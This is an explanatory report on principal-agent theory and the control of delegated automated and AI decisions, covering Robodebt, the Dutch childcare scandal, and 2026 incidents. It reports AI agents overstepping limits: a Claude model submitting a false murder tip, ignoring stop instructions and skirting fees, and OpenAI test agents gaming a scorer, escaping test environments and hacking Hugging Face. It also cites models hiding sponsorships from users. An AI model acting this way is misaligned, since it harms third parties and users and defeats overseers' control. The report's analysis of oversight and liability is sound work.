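|---|---|---|
| Made up results after a tool broke | Unfaithful agent | User |
| Recommended dearer flights despite a request for the cheapest | Unfaithful agent | User |
| Hid income or deleted evidence on request | Faithful agent, bad instruction | Charity or injured employee |
| Gave email records to a stranger | Agent serving someone else | Owner |
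| Chose a product because of the seller's label | Agent partly serving someone else | User |
| Bargained badly | Lack of ability | User |

Agency theory explains unfaithful agents best because it measures losses from the principal's point of view. Its main remedies (screening, monitoring and incentives) all help a principal get what she wants. They also apply to the weak negotiator, a case of adverse selection.

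The same point of view tends to leave out the case of a faithful agent with a bad instruction. Suppose a principal in the tax game has earned $100 and wants to declare nothing. An honest agent that declares the full $100 costs her $35, which is an agency loss by the usual definition. A dishonest agent that declares nothing does exactly what she asked, so it causes no agency loss. Better monitoring would only help her ensure that the agent cheats.

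Economists can add the charity's loss to a model, but then someone other than the principal has to control the agent. Leaving out that loss may have mattered less when all agents were people, because many people refuse to cheat for a principal. In the die-roll task, human agents carried out fewer than half of the requests for full cheating, even though they could have earned more by complying.

The theory's models of agents with several principals come closest to covering an agent that serves someone other than its principal. But a shopper has no reason to check whether a seller's label has swayed her agent if she doesn't know that this can happen.

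## Case reports of automated decisions in government and business

Researchers know what the agent did in an experiment, but in government and business someone has to find out, and then someone with enough power has to stop it. Case reports are useful evidence on both steps because investigators can work out who knew what, and when. The inquiry into Australia's Robodebt scheme obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

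Case reports are selected for failure, because governments don't hold inquiries into benefit systems that pay people the right amount. The reports therefore can't show how often automated decisions go wrong, or whether officials working by hand would have done better.

### How averaging produced false debts

Robodebt began in 2015 as a way to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Parliament was the principal, because it had written the rules on who should get what, and the Department of Human Services was its agent. The department delegated most of the work to software, which compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records.

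Many people on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because higher earnings in a fortnight reduced that fortnight's payment. But the tax office had only the total an employer paid over a longer period, often a year. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the department spread this total evenly over the period and treated the average as the person's true income in each fortnight.

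A simplified example with invented figures shows the result. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A shop employs a casual worker all year but gives her no shifts for the first 13 fortnights, when she claims the benefit. For the other 13, she earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing.

| Each fortnight | While on the benefit | While working |
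|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | None claimed |
| Earnings the software assumes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on that assumption | $50 | None claimed |

She received exactly what she was entitled to, but the software calculates that she was overpaid by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850. The department adds a 10 percent "recovery fee", which brings her debt to $6,435.

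Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but fails for people whose hours vary, who are the most likely to move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

When the department found a mismatch, it first asked the person to explain it, and raised a debt if she didn't reply or if it found her explanation unsatisfactory. Before Robodebt, compliance officers picked out the files that looked most suspicious and often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt they stopped doing this, and the person had to disprove the figure herself, sometimes for periods as far back as 2010. The department cut its monitoring costs mainly by shifting the work of checking to the people it was monitoring.

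The government also had reason to know that the method was unlawful. In December 2014, before the scheme began, its lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which required it to use what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. The government went ahead without changing the law.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them for false debts. The Royal Commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement on its findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

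### Rulings that nobody else could read

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal against their debts, which should have worked as a fire alarm. Kyrou counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 in which it accepted averaging in the circumstances. The University of Sydney (2023) gives a narrower count of 220 rulings that found the scheme invalid.

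The tribunal heard these cases in private and didn't publish its decisions. An appellant who won cleared her own debt, but other people with the same kind of debt never heard about it. Only the department could see the pattern across all the cases, and it didn't tell tribunal members in later cases what their colleagues had decided.

In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two of his questions unanswered. It accepted the ruling in that case but continued averaging, on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected the method.

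The department could have appealed to the tribunal's upper level, where decisions usually become public, but it never did. In May 2018, officials considering one appeal received advice against it because an appeal would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

The money at stake helps explain this. The government collected an average of about $1,970 per person. If the 431 decisions involved debts of that size, giving up all of them would have cost about $850,000, or roughly 0.1 percent of what it collected. Losing one public appeal could have put all of the money at risk. An agency that cared only about revenue would therefore have accepted the small losses rather than risk an appeal.

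Some of the people responsible also seem not to have known what the tribunal was deciding. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she hadn't read one of the key rulings, and that her branch couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. No single reader could be expected to cover that many, but the 431 decisions amount to only about 60 a year, and the department had lawyers reviewing rulings at this level. According to Kyrou, the Royal Commission found that nobody informed the department's most senior official, who had a legal duty to take relevant rulings into account.

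The tribunal ruled against the department in most of its decisions on averaging, but it could only settle individual cases, and the department withheld the results from anyone who could have ended the scheme. This differs from the neglect by overseers that Schillemans and Busuioc describe.

There were also public warnings. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had spotted the error in 2017 and thought the department couldn't possibly be making it. Carney's *Robo-Debt Illegality*, published by AUSPUBLAW in April 2018, described the closed hearings and the missing appeals. The department stopped raising debts based on averages alone 19 months later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's conclusion that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or testing them in court.

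The people with false debts paid first. Taxpayers paid later, when the government had to return the money and fund the inquiry.

### From front-line officials to system designers

The Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the change behind Robodebt long before the scheme began. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), they studied how the Netherlands handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once met applicants and judged each case themselves. Computers later guided them through fixed questions on a screen. Eventually the software decided routine cases alone, and the remaining staff designed the system, answered questions or dealt with objections.

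Bovens and Zouridis argued that automating decisions moves discretion to the people who translate the law into software. If a statute makes benefits depend on income, for example, someone has to decide which records the program will use and what it will do when they are incomplete. These choices settle many cases at once, even though they can look technical, and legislators and courts might never examine them.

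Robodebt fits this account well. A compliance officer who misread a payslip would get one case wrong, whereas the decision to average affected hundreds of thousands. But the discretion passed to senior officials and ministers rather than programmers. They went ahead with averaging after lawyers had warned against it, so "system designers" has to include the people who approve a design.

The shift isn't always harmful. Front-line officials can be prejudiced or inconsistent, and an outsider would have to review thousands of their decisions to notice this. An outsider could find the flaw in Robodebt by reading one rule and applying it to a student with a summer job, provided the government published the rule.

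### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In a later scandal in the Netherlands, officials still reviewed cases. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and reclaimed it if they turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores.

Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. The Dutch data protection authority had concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty also reported that the reviewing officials got no explanation of why an application had scored highly, which left them with the same problem as the loan officer who had only a score to go on.

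The score affected which parents were checked, but the tax authority's interpretation of the law determined how much they had to repay after a mistake. The authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance if parents couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs. Suppose a parent received €8,000 towards a bill of €10,000 but could only prove that she had paid €9,500 of it. A proportional rule would require her to repay 5 percent of the allowance, or €400, but under the all-or-nothing rule she owed the full €8,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

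Officials also chose some of the targets themselves. They investigated childcare agencies they suspected of fraud, and the tax authority stopped payments to large groups of parents who used those agencies. Politicians had contributed to the pressure on officials by calling for tougher action after a widely publicised benefit fraud in 2013. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the parliamentary inquiry's report, blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

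If the model had been fair but the rule just as harsh, parents would still have faced ruinous debts, though perhaps not the same parents. A proportional rule would have reduced the debt of the parent in the example from thousands of euros to hundreds, but the biased model would still have led to more checks on parents without Dutch nationality. The discrimination was therefore partly due to the software, while the size of the debts was mostly due to the law and the people applying it.

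As in Australia, there were early warnings. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The authority's leaders didn't act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised the authority's treatment of the same group in August 2017. By the time the government resigned in January 2021 and promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each, many had spent years in debt.

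Neither system had much in common with a modern AI agent. Robodebt divided a total by a number of fortnights, and the Dutch model ranked applications for officials to read. LSJ's *The winding route to reviewing climate-related administrative decisions* links to an article in which a researcher argues that Robodebt involved no AI, only bad human decisions. Both cases are better evidence about how institutions treat complaints than about what AI will do. The Robodebt software did what the department wanted, but the department did not follow the law. A more capable program with the same instructions might have produced the same debts.

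### A false tip in Philadelphia

Newer cases involve AI agents that choose their own actions. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic was the principal and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the agent. The model's job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect.

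Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that these instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. This is the kind of gap that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described with their robot and vase. An employee with the same instructions would know not to invent evidence about a murder. Anthropic interprets the records as showing that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis could change its view.

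The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. This prevented any harm to the case, but it also left the police with no reason to complain. Fire-alarm oversight depends on victims knowing that something has happened to them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The warning came 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. The police called the delay unacceptable.

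In other cases the models ignored explicit instructions or worked around limits. Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of an online form, but the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the fee. The company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a model can't finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

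ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools. Those environments may have contributed to the incidents. If so, the company was rewarding A while hoping for B, in Kerr's phrase.

Anthropic says the incidents in its October report had minimal impact and were much less serious than others it had disclosed earlier in the year. In some of those earlier cases, models attacked real organisations' systems after a mistake in the setup of a test connected them to the internet. The principal had wrongly told the agent that it was in a simulation. That doesn't fully excuse the models' conduct, because Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing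 to take harmful actions to complete a task.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports how many records the company searched, a number that case reports usually lack. The four incidents amount to about one per 120 million transcripts, but this isn't a failure rate because all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and most of the other transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. One of the incidents also spanned four runs, and the search may have missed other incidents.

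Comparing the companies by their own disclosures is unreliable, because a developer that searches harder will find more to report. In the Philadelphia case, nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the tip if the company hadn't looked for it.

### Hugging Face and the California lawsuit

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more serious. OpenAI was the principal, and the agents were AI models it was testing for hacking ability. About 700 of them took part.

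According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluation group METR, the agents were apparently trying to find out how the automatic scorer for their test worked, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were trying to get a passing score anyway. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. Holmström modelled this kind of manipulation, but in this case it harmed a company that had no part in the test.

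Some caution is needed about these aims. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Because there were so many records, they also had to rely heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping the test environment before the hack. He also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking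 up about safety, which, if true, would have weakened a source of internal warnings.

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing created a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). On this view, it doesn't matter much that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models without adequate supervision.

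The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. It also says it has cooperated with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

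If California wins, OpenAI would pay for some of the harm its agents caused others. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for a company of that size. A court could count violations in other ways, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. The state is also seeking court orders that would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments. These orders would probably change the company's behaviour more than the fines would.

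## Legal and institutional controls on delegated AI decisions

In its lawsuit, California asks a court to deal with harm that AI agents have already done. A principal would usually rather prevent such harm, and each of the four ways to limit agency loss (contract design, screening, monitoring and institutional checks) has a version for software. The earlier experiments and cases give some idea of how well each is likely to work.

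### Permissions instead of pay

In traditional principal-agent theory, contracts influence agents mainly through pay, which does not motivate software. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that trying to make AI agents respond to pay could backfire, since an agent that cared about its own money would have a reason to put it before the user's.

A contract for an AI agent therefore consists mostly of limits, like the legislature's cap on the pollution agency. How well these limits work depends on how the principal imposes them. An instruction to spend no more than $500 works only if the agent obeys it, whereas a payment card that declines charges over $500 works even if the agent doesn't. Evidence supports using the card, since AI agents have broken both spending limits and explicit instructions to stop.

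*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes how such limits could work when AI agents pass tasks to each other. Suppose a traveller gives her AI assistant $2,000 for a trip. The assistant hires a second agent to book the hotel and lets it spend up to $600, only on hotels. The second agent asks a third to compare reviews but gives it no power to spend, so a criminal who hijacked the third agent couldn't use it to buy anything. Agents with poor records would have lower spending caps and closer supervision. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could game this system by building up its record on easy jobs.

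The traveller can't realistically inspect the third agent herself. Under the proposal, the second agent checks the third's work and sends a signed report up the chain. The first agent answers to the traveller for the whole trip and recovers any loss from the second. Long chains would also have "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the traveller for new authority. Since software owns nothing, accepting liability must mean that the company behind the agent will pay.

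Tomašev and colleagues also propose that an agent should delegate a task only if it can verify the result. Otherwise, it should split the task into smaller pieces until it can verify each one. This rule suits writing computer code better than choosing a pleasant hotel. In the hotel case, the multitask model predicts that agents will concentrate on whatever the checks cover.

The framework proposed by Tomašev and colleagues includes a form of bonding, in which the agent's side deposits money and loses it if the work is bad. If careless work saves a provider $10 and customers catch it half the time, the deposit has to exceed $20 to deter it. A customer who disputes the work must put up a matching deposit, which discourages groundless complaints but also valid ones from customers with little cash. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested the framework, and they concede that its checks would cost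 too much for small tasks and could make safety something only some customers can afford.

The businesses an AI agent deals with also limit what it can do. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that fears of runaway AI agents overlook these limits. An agent can't order blueberries unless the shop's computer accepts the order, and the shop can require proof of identity and payment. Shops have good reason to require both because they lose money on bad orders. This protection is weaker on websites that anyone can use without identification, such as the Philadelphia police's tip form.

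### Tests before deployment

Screening should be easier with software than with people, and the experiments on impossible programming tasks suggest that even a short test can expose a model that often cheats. But short tests can't rule out rare failures. If a program makes no serious mistakes in 300 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a program that makes 10,000 decisions a day would make 100 serious mistakes daily. The result also applies only to the version and the kind of case that the principal tested, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

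In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, with rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the staff who oversee it. Where appropriate, the agency must also offer the people affected a prompt human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using systems that do not meet these requirements.

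These rules cover all four kinds of control, but an agency largely judges its own compliance, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system. The rules don't apply to state governments or private companies.

Desai and Riedl suggest that a law could give companies some protection from liability if their products pass rigorous tests. This would encourage testing, but it would also reward companies for passing the test rather than for building a safe product, which is the problem Kerr described in 1975.

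### Logs, samples and complaints

Kolt recommends that AI agents keep logs of their actions, carry identifiers that reveal when software is acting, and be monitored in real time. Software can produce logs easily, but people need a lot of time to read them. If a benefits office makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and a reviewer needs six minutes for each, reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour days.

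A random sample of 100 decisions would take only ten hours to review. If a fault affects 5 percent of decisions, the sample is almost certain to include at least one of them. But if it affects one decision in 1,000, the sample will miss it on nine days out of ten, even though it wrongs ten people a day. Sampling is a good way to find a common fault like Robodebt's averaging, if the reviewers know what people really earned. Complaints are more likely than sampling to reveal rare faults, as long as the people affected realise that something has gone wrong.

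Other AI agents could monitor an agent by reading its logs. Kolt calls this promising but perilous, because the monitoring agents can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor, and people who trust them may watch less closely themselves.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the makers of high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. This requirement was to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

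The experiments on human review suggest that this duty will achieve less than intended, because a person who can override a system may override the wrong decisions. Tomašev and colleagues add that overseers who get too many requests start approving them without thought. They propose letting routine decisions through and asking the overseer for a written justification only when the system is uncertain or the stakes are high. They also warn against giving someone nominal oversight so that she can take the blame. Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments suggest that this could help a company shift blame, since observers held the human more responsible than the AI.

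### Appeals and courts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

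A company might try to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision in two. A German woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. On that view, the lenders owed her an explanation, but they couldn't give one because they didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

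In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a credit agency such as Germany's SCHUFA produces a credit score, that is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority and SCHUFA had real authority, and the court based its ruling on real authority. The same reasoning could apply to software whose recommendations a loan officer almost never rejects.

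Companies have also tried to pass responsibility to the software. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the website correctly said that customers could not claim the reduction after travelling, and Air Canada refused to refund Moffatt.

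In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It also found that Moffatt had no reason to double-check one part of the website against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

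The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its logic is useful for agency theory because the tribunal placed the loss on the party that could test and correct the chatbot. The sum awarded is too small to change much by itself. If only one misled customer in a hundred brought a claim, each mistake would cost the airline about C$8 on average.

Individual claims also may not stop a faulty system. Article 22 lets a person contest an automated decision about her, but Robodebt continued even after hundreds of its victims had won their cases. An appeal system therefore needs someone who collects the results and has the power to stop the software. The American memorandum comes closer by requiring agencies to shut down systems that break its rules, though it relies on the agencies to do so themselves.

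### Duties written for people

The law of agency, developed over centuries, covers people who act for others, such as brokers, and imposes duties on them toward the principal. An agent must be loyal, which rules out secret commissions, and must disclose facts that the principal would want to know. Because of these duties, the principal does not have to write a contract that covers every possible betrayal.

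Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents can't fulfil the legal duties of an agent. One reason is that users share control of the software with the companies that train it, run it and write its standing instructions, and can't tell whose wishes come first. Desai and Riedl point out that OpenAI's published rules from February 2025 required its models to put the platform's instructions first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's. An AI shopping assistant could follow such rules fully and still put the shop's interests ahead of the customer's.

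Desai and Riedl give the example of someone who asks an AI agent for a phonograph costing less than $450. The agent buys one for $350 because the company behind it earns a commission from the shop, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The user is satisfied but has paid $50 more than she needed to. According to Cheong and colleagues, researchers who tested 23 language models in 2026 found that when standing instructions promoted sponsored products, most models would recommend them over cheaper equivalents and conceal the sponsorship.

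A human agent must disclose what he knows or should know. This duty is hard to apply to AI because, as Kolt explains, scientists can't yet establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. The threat of punishment, which keeps many human agents honest, doesn't help with AI models.

Neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl would simply apply agency law to software. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and want developers to train models to be loyal and to disclose that they are software. An auditor can test whether a model is loyal in this sense without knowing what information the model has, by repeatedly offering it the same phonograph at $300 and $350, much as Cherep and colleagues did with their shopping agents.

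Kolt thinks loyalty to the user isn't enough, because a loyal agent may harm others, as some did in the tax game. He wants AI agents to consider a wider range of interests. Desai and Riedl object that an agent serving many interests needs to know which comes first, and that Kolt doesn't say. This is a serious gap, though legal limits could fill part of it by ruling out fraud whatever the user wants. Their other objection, that he calls monitoring infeasible and then recommends it, is weaker. Software can record far more than people can review, so a log may be worth keeping even if nobody reads most of it.

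Kolt warns that agency law could reward neglect, because a principal is less likely to be liable for an agent she doesn't control. A company might therefore escape liability by failing to control its software. He would instead base liability on who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it, and would hold companies responsible for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an AI agent. Under these tests, liability would usually fall on the developer or the business that deploys the agent, as it did in Moffatt's case.

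Few governments have written rules specifically for AI agents. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found only one dedicated framework, which Singapore published in January 2026.

### Keeping the power to take a decision back

Delegating decisions to AI poses a danger for governments even when the software makes no mistakes. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that public bodies should delegate to AI only in ways that people can assess, reverse and contest. Officials must be able to understand how the software decides, return the work to people if necessary, and correct decisions that citizens successfully challenge.

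The second condition is the easiest to lose without noticing. When software works well, a government agency has little reason to keep the staff who used to do the job. Suppose the staff cost $10 million a year, and the agency lets them go because a vendor offers to replace them for $6 million. A few years later, rehiring and retraining a team would cost $8 million on top of its annual pay. The vendor could then charge almost $18 million for the next year and still be cheaper that year than going back to people. The agency has also lost the people who could tell whether the software still worked well. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success".

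An agency can protect itself by keeping some of the capacity it had before delegating. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that software could do, so that they keep their skills. This looks wasteful while the software works and is therefore an obvious target for budget cuts.

Wuttke and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain to test how citizens react. Each person read three descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare and bail. Officials did the work in some descriptions, and AI did it with clear benefits in others. Some of the AI descriptions included a warning that the system was hard to understand, give up or challenge.

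Reading about the benefits of AI raised people's average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a 7-point scale, but it also raised their sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. Among people who read any of the three warnings, the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4, and trust fell below the level for human officials. Roughly two thirds or more of them wanted the government to use less AI.

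The experiment shows that people dislike these risks when someone points them out, but it can't show how often governments become dependent on AI. It also didn't test warnings about the failings of human officials, who can be hard to understand and challenge too. Sandri and Novelli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, likewise see AI as amplifying existing democratic problems, and argue for focusing on whether institutions can assess the systems they rely on.

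### The case for delegating more

Controls also have drawbacks, some of which affect people who never complain. A family that waits three months for a benefit because a person has to review every file suffers a loss, but no inquiry will investigate the delay. An overseer who sees only the software's mistakes will demand too much review, much like a regulator who delays a good medicine. Wuttke and colleagues cite an estimate that the British government handles around a billion small transactions a year, many of them routine. In their experiment, 45 percent of those who read about human officials wanted the government to use more AI.

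Software can also be more consistent than people. Two caseworkers may treat the same application differently, and the same caseworker may be harsher on a bad day. A program whose code and settings don't change gives the same answer to the same facts, although many language models do so only if their operators take care to ensure it. A program with a bad rule applies it to everyone, as Robodebt did, but officials can also correct that rule once for all cases.

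Kolt has doubts about monitoring, but he accepts that AI agents can be easier to study than people in some respects, because they can log their actions and researchers can experiment on them. An auditor who suspects discrimination can change an applicant's nationality, leave everything else unchanged, and run the case again. With a human official, the auditor could only compare applicants who also differ in other ways.

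These advantages are greatest when mistakes are easy to detect and reverse. Tomašev and colleagues include both among the features they use to decide how much freedom an AI agent should have. A city could let software renew parking permits by itself, then check a small sample of its decisions and refund anyone it wrongly refused. If the software proposed taking a child into care, a refund or apology could not undo a mistake, so the city would need a person with the time and knowledge to reach her own decision first.
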